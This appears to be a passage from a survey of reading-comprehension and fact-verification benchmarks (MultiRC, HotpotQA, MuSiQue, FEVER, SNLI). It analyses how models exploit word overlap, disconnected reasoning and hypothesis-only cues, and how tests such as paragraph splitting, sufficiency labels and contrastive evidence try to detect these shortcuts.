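However, BERT with the whole paragraph was a weak baseline, scoring only about ten points above always answering "false". It gained about six points when Carton, Kanoria and Tan showed it only the human rationale. In *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) found a larger gain with GPT, an early OpenAI language model. They measured F1, which compares the answers a model accepts for each question with the correct ones. GPT scored 68.7 with the whole text and 78.1 with only the marked sentences. Accepting every answer would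 score 61.0.

BERT's similar scores with one sentence and with the whole paragraph therefore reflect its limited use of the additional sentences more than whether MultiRC's questions need them.

### Rejecting an answer for lack of support

The single-sentence model chose a sentence marked as evidence in 79.4 percent of the cases where it correctly accepted an answer, but in only 36.2 percent of the cases where it correctly rejected one. Training with the evidence marks raised the second figure to 80.3 percent, but Glockner and colleagues found that the model's best accuracy did not improve, so it evidently didn't need the marked sentences to answer "false".

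In a follow-up test with all the marked evidence deleted from the paragraphs, the ordinary BERT still labelled 81.8 percent of the false answers correctly, but only 28.4 percent of the true ones.

The first number doesn't establish that BERT can do without the evidence, because deleting evidence can't make a false answer true. If a paragraph no longer explains lightning, a careful reader should reject both "burning gas" and "the discharge of electrons." A reader who rejected every unsupported answer would score 100 percent on the false answers and zero on the true ones. The 28.4 percent is more suspicious because BERT accepted those answers without any marked support, though some may have had support in sentences that nobody marked.

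With the evidence removed, BERT answered "false" for about 72 percent of the true answers and 82 percent of the false ones, so it barely distinguished them. This result fits equally well with a model that checks for supporting evidence and one that uses a crude rule to reject any answer whose words don't appear together in a sentence. Both would answer "false" when the evidence is missing, so counting correct "false" labels can't distinguish them. Glockner and colleagues recommend that future datasets include questions that the text can't answer.

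The single-sentence model's rationales are also harder to interpret when it answers "false". It gives that label only if no sentence makes it more confident in "true". The chosen sentence determines the label, but the model may reject the answer because the other sentences don't support it strongly enough.

In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted about three quarters of the sentences from 200 FEVER documents and asked OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to judge claims about them. The model recovered the original label 25.2 points more often when they kept the sentences most relevant to a different claim about the same document than when they kept random sentences.

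Yao and colleagues then scored the same answers against the text that remained. They counted the original label as correct if all of a claim's evidence remained, and "not enough info" as correct if none did. The difference between the conditions fell to −1.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When a model gives the original label without any evidence, this rule counts the answer as an error, whereas the first rule counted it as correct.

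### Matching words

Glockner and colleagues found that the single-sentence model mostly accepted an answer when the chosen sentence shared many words with that answer, while overlap with the question mattered less. When asked what kind of energy position creates, the model accepted the correct answer, "potential", because of a sentence about an object that "has the potential to move", where "potential" has a different sense. For a question about where Jenny and her friends fell asleep, it wrongly accepted "in the water" after choosing the sentence "They changed into their bathing suits and went to the water."

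MultiRC's single-sentence check could not detect this because participants saw no proposed answers. A reader can't work out what lightning is from "Eventually the electrons are discharged" alone, but when "The discharge of electrons" is proposed as an answer, the shared words make it look right.

To see how far word matching could go, Glockner and colleagues built a much simpler classifier. It gives each sentence a score:

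r = 0.4 × (words shared with the question) + 1.0 × (words shared with the answer)

If we count only exact matches between content words, the sentence about electrons scores 1.0 for "electrons", and the sentence about seeing lightning scores 0.8 for "see" and "lightning". The classifier picks the sentence about electrons and predicts the label from only two numbers, that sentence's overlap with the question and its overlap with the answer. The classifier's F1 on the test set, averaged over the two labels, was 58.1.

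Khashabi and colleagues, who created MultiRC, had found a similar weakness. Their classifier, trained on word overlap and text lengths, scored 66.1 on the F1 measure that Wang and colleagues later used, compared with 86.4 for people. In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) tested whether such cues also reveal where the evidence is. They marked the supporting sentences for 50 MultiRC questions and trained a classifier to find them from a sentence's position and its overlap with the question. It reached an F1 of 40 percent, the second highest among the six datasets they studied. Word overlap is therefore a useful clue in MultiRC, but far from enough to solve it.

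### Sorting the questions by difficulty

To test whether BERT does well mainly on questions that one sentence can answer, Glockner and colleagues replaced the failed run and grouped the test items by how many of three good single-sentence models got them right. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two labels.

| Single-sentence models that were right | Items | Word-overlap classifier | BERT, whole paragraph |
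|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 69.7 | 93.3 |
| Two | 1,114 | 45.2 | 65.7 |
| One | 779 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| None | 641 | 28.8 | 11.8 |

They concluded that high performance on MultiRC does not indicate that a model has reasoned successfully over several sentences. They also pointed out that the word-overlap classifier's 69.7 on the easiest group is higher than any BERT model's score on the full test set. That comparison is unfair because it compares a score on an easy half of the data with scores on all of it. BERT scored 93.3 on the same easy items.

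The grouping has a more serious problem. The single-sentence models and the ordinary BERT started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples, so they probably find the same items easy. BERT will then tend to do well on the items that all three single-sentence models got right, whatever the reason. The single-sentence models did tend to fail on the same items. They were right about 68 percent of the time, so if their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 3 percent of the items, but they all failed on 13 percent.

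A useful control would be to sort the items by how often other whole-paragraph BERT models answer them correctly. If the scores fell just as steeply, the pattern would reveal little about single sentences. The easiest group also mixes different kinds of items, since a model that answers "false" whenever it finds no matching words will consistently label many false answers correctly.

BERT scored 11.8 on the items in the last row. If these items simply required a skill that BERT lacked, guessing would have given it a score of around 50. A score this low means that BERT made the same mistakes as the single-sentence models. A shared shortcut such as word matching would explain this, and the word-overlap classifier also did badly on these items.

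Faulty labels could contribute too. Schlegel and colleagues judged the expected answer debatable for 28 percent of their 50 questions. In some cases a more precise answer was available, and in others it was unclear whether each correct option had to be a complete answer on its own.

### Right for the right reasons?

Glockner and colleagues also built a model that could select up to two sentences. After training with the annotators' marks, it gave the correct label and selected every marked sentence for 7.1 percent of the items. They say that, if MultiRC's marks are complete, the model did not classify the other 92.9 percent correctly for the right reasons.

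The 92.9 percent figure mostly reflects the model's limits. About 28 percent of the training items need three or more sentences, so a model restricted to two must fail on similar test items. Although every item needs at least two sentences, the model selected two for only about half of them. It also mislabeled about a third of the items, and these count towards the figure too.

The model was also poorly equipped to connect two sentences. BERT processed each one separately, and the model then merged the two results by keeping the larger value in each position. When BERT processed "This is what we see as lightning", it had no access to the previous sentence, so it couldn't resolve what "This" meant. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that this way of combining sentences was not ideal.

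A smaller test of the same model is more convincing. When trained without the marks, the two-sentence model chose just one sentence 99 percent of the time. Glockner and colleagues looked at cases where the version trained with marks chose that same sentence plus another. When this version accepted an answer, the shared sentence alone would have led to the same label in 96.8 percent of cases, so training with marks had taught the model to select a second sentence that it rarely needed.

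### Stronger models

The small gap between one sentence and the whole paragraph did not hold for a better reader. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, used a larger BERT that had first practised on school exam questions. These are its accuracies on MultiRC:

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 78.0 |
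| Words shuffled within each sentence | 71.4 |
| One sentence, the most similar to the question | 67.9 |
| No paragraph | 61.7 |
| No paragraph and no question | 57.2 |

Here, limiting the model to one sentence lowered its score by ten points instead of one. But the test probably exaggerates the drop, because Sugawara and colleagues chose the sentence by its overlap with the question and ignored the proposed answer. For the lightning question, this method favours "This is what we see as lightning" over the sentence about electrons. Unlike Glockner and colleagues, they also didn't train the model on single sentences. The shuffled sentences show that even the stronger BERT could answer many questions without relying on word order.

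Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2019), in *Quick and (not so) Dirty*, searched for sentences that matched both the question and the answer, and gave them to a large BERT model. On the F1 measure that Wang and colleagues used, it scored 66.2 with one sentence, 69.1 with three and 71.2 with five. This improvement doesn't prove that BERT combined the sentences, since a longer selection is also more likely to include the one sentence needed to answer the question. The same model scored only 65.7 with the whole passage. Yadav and colleagues list a maximum input of 128 tokens, about half the length of an average MultiRC paragraph. If that limit also applied to the whole-passage test, much of the text never reached BERT.

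The recent language model gpt-6-luna scored 88.2 percent on the 300 MultiRC paragraphs that Yao and colleagues used. Answering "no" every time would score 55.6 percent. Yao and colleagues defined "no" as "not supported or incorrect", so the model should reject even a true answer if its evidence has been removed.

One of their examples shows that a MultiRC question can need fewer sentences than its annotator listed. The question is what was going on with Pushkin in 1820, and the correct answer is that he was being transferred from the capital. The annotator listed two sentences, one about a poem he published that year and one about the transfer. Given only the transfer sentence and an unrelated one, the model still gave the correct answer a probability of 1.00. When it saw neither listed sentence, the probability was 0.00, so it wasn't answering from memory.

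Yao and colleagues did not test single sentences systematically, but their random deletions allow a rough estimate. Accuracy on most of the questions was about 68 percent when a quarter of the sentences remained and 76 percent when half did. Suppose each question has two marked sentences. The first three rows of the table show how often the necessary evidence would survive under different assumptions. The last two rows show how much of the paragraph's benefit to gpt-6-luna remained, depending on its assumed accuracy without evidence.

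| | A quarter kept | Half kept |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences needed | 6% | 25% |
| One particular sentence needed | 25% | 50% |
| Either sentence enough | 44% | 75% |
| Observed, if accuracy without evidence is 55.6% | 38% | 63% |
| Observed, if accuracy without evidence is 66% | 9% | 45% |

The 66 percent baseline is roughly GPT-4's score in Elbakian and Carton's test after they deleted the marked evidence. With that baseline, the results fall between what we would expect if questions needed both sentences and if they needed one. With the lower baseline, they fall between what we would expect if questions needed one particular sentence and if either would do. MultiRC probably contains a mixture of these cases, but we can't determine the proportions from these figures.

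gpt-6-luna's answers do depend on the marked evidence. Yao and colleagues examined answers that were correct with the full text but changed after text was deleted. Restoring some of the deleted evidence corrected 26.8 percentage points more of these answers than adding the same number of sentences that were not evidence for any question.

The model also did well with words scattered across the paragraph. Its accuracy was 80.8 percent when a compression program kept the most informative quarter of the text by selecting individual words, compared with 68.3 percent for random whole sentences of the same total length. The compressed text kept nearly twice as many of the evidence's content words as the random sentences did. After Yao and colleagues adjusted for this and for how many of the proposed answer's words survived, the advantage fell from 12.5 points to 4.9. The model may be combining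 facts from several sentences or matching the words of the answer. Restoring each marked sentence alone, and then both together, would show how often the model needs both.

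## How much of a multi-hop score comes from facts used separately?

Researchers have run tests much like this on HotpotQA, a widely used dataset of multi-hop questions, but they removed whole paragraphs rather than sentences. A multi-hop question takes at least two steps to answer, and each step, or "hop", supplies something the next one needs. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed workers the opening paragraphs of two related Wikipedia articles and asked for a question that required both. One of the dataset's 112,779 questions asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun.

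About four fifths of the questions are "bridge" questions like this one, in which a shared name leads from one paragraph to the other. The rest compare two things, such as two bands by their number of members. Workers also marked the sentences they had used. These sentences, called supporting facts, serve as the dataset's human rationales.

A model reads the two supporting paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, other Wikipedia paragraphs that share words with the question. It answers "yes", "no" or with a phrase from the text. Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer matches the correct one, while F1 here measures how many words the two answers share.

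### Questions that one paragraph can answer

Yang and colleagues judged that about 6 of 100 sampled questions could be answered from one of the two supporting paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found many more. They built a version of BERT that reads each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model can't combine paragraphs, but it reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time.

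One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended first step is to learn that the reserve protects bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can skip that step and find the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", in that paragraph.

People can answer many bridge questions without the paragraph that leads to the answer. On 200 of these questions, graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4, while another group who did not see that paragraph still reached 82.1. When Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 had distractors too weak to compete with the right answer, 26 contained details that a reader could ignore, 8 were one-step questions, and 4 had faulty answers.

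The single-paragraph model did about as well as chance on comparison questions that clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2 percent of HotpotQA's questions, compared with 5.4 percent for random choice. They also made a multiple-choice version, on which a model that was not given the text scored 68.0 percent and the best model trained on that version scored 70.0 percent. Many of the wrong options were easy to rule out because they were random names from the paragraphs, but the result fits the MultiRC finding that a proposed answer made the task easier.

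These experiments show that a shortcut can solve many of the questions, but not that a model able to combine paragraphs solves them that way. The students who did well without a paragraph would presumably have used it if they had seen it.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) come closer to the second question in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*. They trained one BERT model on only the paragraph with the answer, and another on both supporting paragraphs in order. Adding the other supporting paragraph raised F1 only from 77.9 to 79.2. Either that paragraph added little useful information or BERT used it poorly. When they added a component that explicitly matches the two paragraphs against each other, F1 rose to 80.8, so BERT had left at least some useful information unused.

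### Splitting the supporting facts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, tried to estimate how much of any model's score is possible without connecting the facts. In their example, the question is which country gained independence in the year the Cold War started. One paragraph gives 1947 as the start of the Cold War, and another gives the same year for India's independence. A careful reader uses the year from the first paragraph to find the second.

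A model could instead look for a paragraph about a country becoming independent, find only one, and answer "India". It could separately pick out the only paragraph that mentions the Cold War. Its answer and its evidence would both be right, even though it never compared the dates. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, and they test for it as follows:

1. Make two copies of the ten paragraphs. Remove the Cold War paragraph from one copy and the India paragraph from the other.
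2. Run the model on each copy separately, and record its answer and its confidence.
3. Keep the more confident answer and score it against the correct one.
4. Compare this score with the model's score on all ten paragraphs, and count the lower of the two as disconnected.

For each question, then:

disconnected part = min(F1 with all paragraphs, F1 from the split copies)

connected part = F1 with all paragraphs − disconnected part

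Suppose a model correctly answers "India" when given all ten paragraphs. Without the Cold War paragraph, it still answers "India", with a confidence of 0.8. Without the India paragraph, it names another country, with a confidence of 0.3. The test uses the higher-confidence answer, "India", so the full point for this question counts as disconnected.

There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to split a question's n supporting facts into two groups, which is 3 ways for three facts and 7 for four. The test uses the split with the highest score, because a model that can skip even one connection has not combined all the facts.

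For supporting facts, the test merges the model's selections from the two copies. If the model finds the India paragraph in one copy and the Cold War paragraph in the other, the merged selection is perfect.

The third step makes the result depend on how confident a model is when it is wrong. If the model in the example named the other country with a confidence of 0.9, the test would keep that answer and count the whole point as connected, even though the model would still have found "India" without the Cold War paragraph. A model that is overconfident on incomplete text, as many are, can therefore appear to connect facts more often than it does.

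### What the split revealed

Trivedi and colleagues tested XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, and a much simpler recurrent network that Yang and colleagues published with the dataset. XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9. According to the test, it could have earned 54.4 of those points without connecting facts, while the other 17.5 needed connected facts. The recurrent network scored 60.2, and roughly the same number of its points needed connected facts. Most of XLNet's lead of almost 12 points therefore came from answers that were available without connecting the paragraphs.

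The pattern was similar when a model also had to identify the supporting paragraphs. XLNet led by 14 points on this combined score, but only 3 of those points came from the connected part.

The incomplete texts were unfamiliar to the models, so the researchers repeated the test after fine-tuning them on 1 and then 5 percent of the split data. The results barely changed. They also ran the test on an XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't combine facts from different paragraphs. As expected, it scored almost the same with the split copies as with the full text.

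The 17.5 points still don't measure how XLNet reached its answers, because it may work differently with all ten paragraphs than with one missing. The students' F1 fell by only about 5 points without the linking paragraph, but that doesn't show that people hardly ever connect facts. (The comparison is rough, since the students answered only bridge questions and always had the paragraph containing the answer.) XLNet had to give an answer even when a paragraph was missing, and "India" is a sensible guess when one country in the text becomes independent.

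Trivedi and colleagues also trained XLNet directly on the split copies, to see how well a model could do on HotpotQA with disconnected reasoning alone. It reached F1 scores of 59.8 for answers, 75.7 for supporting sentences and 91.2 for supporting paragraphs. So a model can identify nearly all the supporting paragraphs without using one to find the other. In HotpotQA, a model rationale that matches the human rationale is therefore weak evidence that the model combined the facts in it.

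### Asking whether the text is sufficient

A person who guesses "India" can also notice that the text never says when the Cold War started. Trivedi and colleagues used this difference to make the dataset harder to solve by disconnected reasoning. They turned each question into three versions:

- One has both supporting paragraphs but lacks a random distractor, so that all three versions are equally long. Its label is "sufficient".
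- One lacks the first supporting paragraph. Its label is "insufficient".
- One lacks the second supporting paragraph. Its label is also "insufficient".

A model scores zero on the question unless it labels all three correctly, in which case its answer to the sufficient version is scored as usual. Suppose the Cold War paragraph is missing and a distractor describes a war that started in 1950. A model that only looks for the start of a war and for a country's independence will find both and label the text sufficient. It could avoid this mistake by comparing the dates, because 1950 does not match 1947.

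After the change, the F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7. The score is still high because a model can sometimes tell separately whether each supporting paragraph is present, which lets it label all three versions without comparing them.

A harder test is useful only if it is hard for the intended reason, so the researchers checked two other explanations for XLNet's lower score. First, a distractor might replace a missing paragraph, which would make the "insufficient" label wrong. People checked 115 distractors and found only 2 that could serve as replacements. The researchers estimated that such cases would lower a perfect reader's exact-match score by about 6 points, while XLNet's fell by about 18. Second, the score might have fallen because the test requires getting three things right instead of one. But when the researchers made three versions that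 all kept both supporting paragraphs, and required correct answers to all three, XLNet's score hardly changed.

### Adding a false trail

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, had earlier added text instead of removing it. One question asks where a former employer of the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The employer is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without identifying the employer. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

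To block it, they copied the paragraph with the answer, changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaced the company's name with an unrelated title. The text then contained two headquarters, but only one belonged to Warrier's employer. They added four such paragraphs for each paragraph with an answer. The exact-match score of a model based on the original HotpotQA system fell from 42.3 to 26.7. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, 96.3 percent included text from a false paragraph. *Ask to Understand* (2022) reports a significant drop for a later model, DFGN, on the same kind of data.

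This is stronger evidence of what a model does than the split copies are. All the original evidence is still there, so a model that follows the link from Warrier to his employer should not change its answer.

When Jiang and Bansal included false paragraphs in the training data, the score on the harder test rose to 37.7, but this doesn't prove that the model had learned to connect the facts. It could have learned new shortcuts instead, as a single-paragraph BERT apparently did in an experiment by Min and colleagues. When they replaced HotpotQA's distractors with real Wikipedia paragraphs chosen to fool this BERT, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Training on similar distractors brought it back up to 60.1, although the model still read one paragraph at a time.

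Trivedi and colleagues compared the two repairs using a score that requires both the answer and the supporting sentences. A model trained for disconnected reasoning reached an F1 of 47 on the data with false paragraphs, 36 on the data with sufficiency labels, and 33 on the data with both.

### Building questions from single steps

Both repairs start from existing questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead built new questions out of simple ones in *MuSiQue*. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be combined with a question about who succeeded Sam Nujoma to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

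The researchers explain their aim with a small calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all k steps of a question right with probability p^k. If it can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, this shortcut succeeds with probability r however many steps the question has. With p = 0.9 and four steps, working through every step succeeds about 66 percent of the time, so a shortcut that works 70 percent of the time is the better strategy. They therefore wanted r to be smaller than p^k.

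To keep r low, the researchers hid the linking name in each second step, leaving a question like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models with ten paragraphs. They dropped the question if the models could still answer it, and kept only 26.5 percent of the second steps. They also dropped first steps that models could answer without any text. Each of the 24,814 finished questions has two to four steps and comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that contain the answers to other questions. The training and test data share no steps, answers to steps or supporting paragraphs.

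These precautions had large effects. A model that answers from a single paragraph had an F1 of 32.0 on MuSiQue. Its F1 rose to 59.2 without the filter for linking names, and to 85.1 with a random split of the training and test data. Overlap between training and test questions was thus a bigger source of shortcuts than weak links between the steps.

A model could reach an F1 of 37.8 on MuSiQue by disconnected reasoning, compared with 68.8 on HotpotQA and 63.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop dataset. (HotpotQA's figure is higher than the earlier 59.8 partly because the model was different.) But models did worse on MuSiQue in general. With all the paragraphs, the same kind of model scored 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so disconnected reasoning could reach about 80 percent of its score on both datasets. By this measure, MuSiQue lowers the score available from shortcuts without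 changing how much of a model's success they could explain.

A model that split each question into steps and answered them in turn had an F1 of 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. If we treat F1 as a probability, p is about 0.76, and the formula predicts 44 for three steps and 34 for four, which is fairly close. A model that read everything at once stayed near 42 whatever the number of steps, as we would expect if it skipped to the last step, though the longer questions may also differ in other ways.

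A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, includes each question twice, once with all the text needed to answer it and once with the answer to one step missing, and a model has to tell the two apart. The single-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 on the ordinary test questions to 2.3, while the best model that could combine paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8. As with HotpotQA, the gap between models that can combine facts and one that can't was much wider when they had to judge whether the text was sufficient than when they only had to answer. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a model that sees one paragraph has little basis for judging what is missing from the others.

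### Where the split test does not fit

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the facts as an unordered set, which suits separate Wikipedia paragraphs but not the continuous text of MultiRC. In the lightning example, deleting the first sentence leaves the "This" in the second with nothing to refer to. A model could detect the gap from the broken text alone, so they suggest replacing facts carefully instead of dropping them.

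The test also penalises a model that has already learned one of the facts. If a model has learned that the Cold War began in 1947 and uses the date to find India, it has connected two facts, but the test counts its answer as disconnected. The researchers expect the sufficiency labels to reduce this problem, because a model that connects facts has an advantage in judging whether the text contains enough of them.

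### Later results

Other researchers have since used the split copies to compare training methods. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, tried to distinguish what a model predicts using one paragraph, the remaining paragraphs, or all of them together, so that training would strengthen predictions that use them all. Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, compared three versions of T5, a language model that writes its answer as text. The first writes only the answer, the second lists its evidence before answering, and the third does the same but also receives the Wikipedia links between paragraphs. The table shows answer F1 on HotpotQA.

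| Model | All paragraphs | Split copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet (Trivedi and colleagues) | 71.9 | 54.4 | 17.5 |
| XLNet (Guo and colleagues) | 76.2 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| BERT (Guo and colleagues) | 74.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| BERT with the new training | 74.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| T5, answer only | 75.2 | 51.1 | 24.1 |
| T5, evidence first | 75.7 | 45.5 | 30.2 |
| T5, evidence first, with links | 77.6 | 44.7 | 32.9 |

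XLNet's two results differ by more than 8 points, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. Differences within a study are more informative. T5 was about as accurate when it listed its evidence first, but it did worse on the split copies. It may have come to depend more on the connection between paragraphs, or it may perform badly when it has to list two pieces of evidence and one is missing. The split test can't distinguish these explanations. Guo and colleagues' training method lowered the split score for three of the four models they tried and raised it for DFGN, from 44.5 to 48.3.

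On MuSiQue, Ramesh and colleagues' best T5 model reached an F1 of 56.9, while people scored 78.0 when the dataset was introduced. All these models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what today's language models can do.

Researchers still use MuSiQue to test multi-hop reasoning. *ConRAG* (2026) describes MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable validation questions, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates models on the same set. This set leaves out the paired questions whose text is insufficient to answer them, on which the single-paragraph model scored almost nothing. A high score on the answerable questions alone could therefore include many answers the model reached without connecting the facts.

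## How can a shortcut be detected when it sits inside the rationale?

The tests on HotpotQA remove or add paragraphs but leave the question unchanged. Many other deletion tests also leave the claim or question intact, so a giveaway phrase in it survives every deletion. A giveaway word can also be among the words annotators marked. Suppose an annotator marks "nobody" in a hypothesis as a reason for the label "contradiction", and a model predicts a contradiction whenever it sees that word. The model's rationale will match the human one, and its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores will both look excellent, even though the model never compares the hypothesis with the premise.

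### When the claim gives away the label

Suppose a model predicts "refuted" for the FEVER claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" from the words "did not" alone, with a probability of 0.9. If researchers keep the claim in every input, the probability stays at 0.9. The sufficiency drop is therefore 0, which is a perfect score, and comprehensiveness is also 0.

If researchers count the claim as part of the rationale, as Carton and colleagues did, the comprehensiveness test also deletes "did not" from the claim. The probability might then fall from 0.9 to 0.5, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.4, and the model would appear to use evidence that it ignored.

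Redundant evidence, such as the two sentences about Joan Crawford's marriages, can produce the same pair of scores as a giveaway claim, even if the model reads the document properly. The table shows made-up probabilities that three models assign to the correct label when a document states its evidence twice.

| Input | Reads only the claim | Reads the document | Reads the document, but guesses from the claim if there is none |
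|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and full document | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Claim and marked sentence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Claim and the rest of the document | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Claim alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Claim and evidence for the opposite label | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on the first three rows, where the models are identical. Testing the claim alone identifies the model that never uses the document, but it also flags a model that has learned the shortcut and uses it only when the document is missing. Telling these two models apart requires changing the evidence.

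### Training a model on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a new model that researchers train and test without part of the input the task is supposed to require. The best-known examples come from SNLI, a dataset for which workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent.

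The workers seem to have relied on a few habits. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral pairs, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, they used negation, or an activity such as sleeping that rules out most others. The word "cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many premises describe dogs. The guidelines may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example of entailment replaced two running dogs with "animals outdoors".

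*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of test on ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on pairs written by language models, so using models instead of workers doesn't solve the problem. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs did much better on other models' pairs than on SNLI, so the models' pairs may share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

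For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7 percent accuracy on three equally common labels. To find the phrases responsible, they scored each phrase w for each label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [p(l | w) / p(l)]

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely, and the factor p(w, l) keeps rare phrases from ranking highest. For "refuted", the highest-scoring phrases after "did not" include "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to". Between 87 and 90 percent of their occurrences in the training claims were in refuted ones.

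A claim-only model could also succeed by knowing facts about the world. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an older type of model. It scored 57.3 percent when it started from word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1 percent when it started from random ones, so most of its success did not depend on prior knowledge. However, BERT learned from Wikipedia before it saw any claims, so more of its score could come from knowing facts.

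RoBERTa had a similar result in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), scoring 61.5 percent on claims alone and 88.9 percent with evidence. Without the "not enough information" claims, the scores were 79.1 and 92.2 percent. ERASER also leaves out those claims, so a model could come fairly close to a good score on its version of FEVER without reading a document.

### What a partial-input baseline leaves open

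These results show that the claims and hypotheses contain shortcuts, but not that a model given the whole input uses them, because the baseline is a different model and had only the claims or hypotheses to learn from.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to close this gap by splitting the test pairs into those that fastText got right and those it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three models that read both sentences, scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the hypothesis. But a model that used hypotheses in exactly the same way as fastText would have scored zero on the second group, so DIIN must have used the premise for many pairs. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, as with the MultiRC questions that Glockner and colleagues sorted by difficulty.

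Srikanth and Rudinger tested the full-input models in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a partial-input baseline labelled correctly and edited the rest of the input so that a different label became correct. The full-input models could change their prediction to match the edit even when the unedited part pointed strongly to the old label. The models had learned to use the premise even though they could often have predicted the labels in their training data without it.

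A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline fails. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. The letter A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F, and neutral if it contains D. Other letters combine in the same way, and no single letter favours any label. A model that sees only one sentence can learn nothing from the code, but a model that sees both can use it to label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

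They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1 percent, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the pairs it had got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis describes a young boy crying, and the premise's last noun is "camera". Children in SNLI's premises tend to smile at cameras, though the word itself doesn't contradict crying. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since the last noun is sometimes what the hypothesis is about.

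### Evidence that reverses the label

Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the claim alone is useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label that expresses the opposite fact. Crossing the two pairs gives two more, with the opposite label:

| Claim | Evidence (summarised) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Thirteen seasons as the Lakers' point guard | Refuted (original pair) |
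| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | An entire career with the Giants | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | An entire career with the Giants | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Thirteen seasons as the Lakers' point guard | Supported |

The researchers expanded 239 original claim-evidence pairs to 956, so that every claim appears once with each label, as does every piece of evidence. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94 percent of the time.

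BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3 percent on the newly written and crossed pairs. NSMN, the leading system at the time, fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent.

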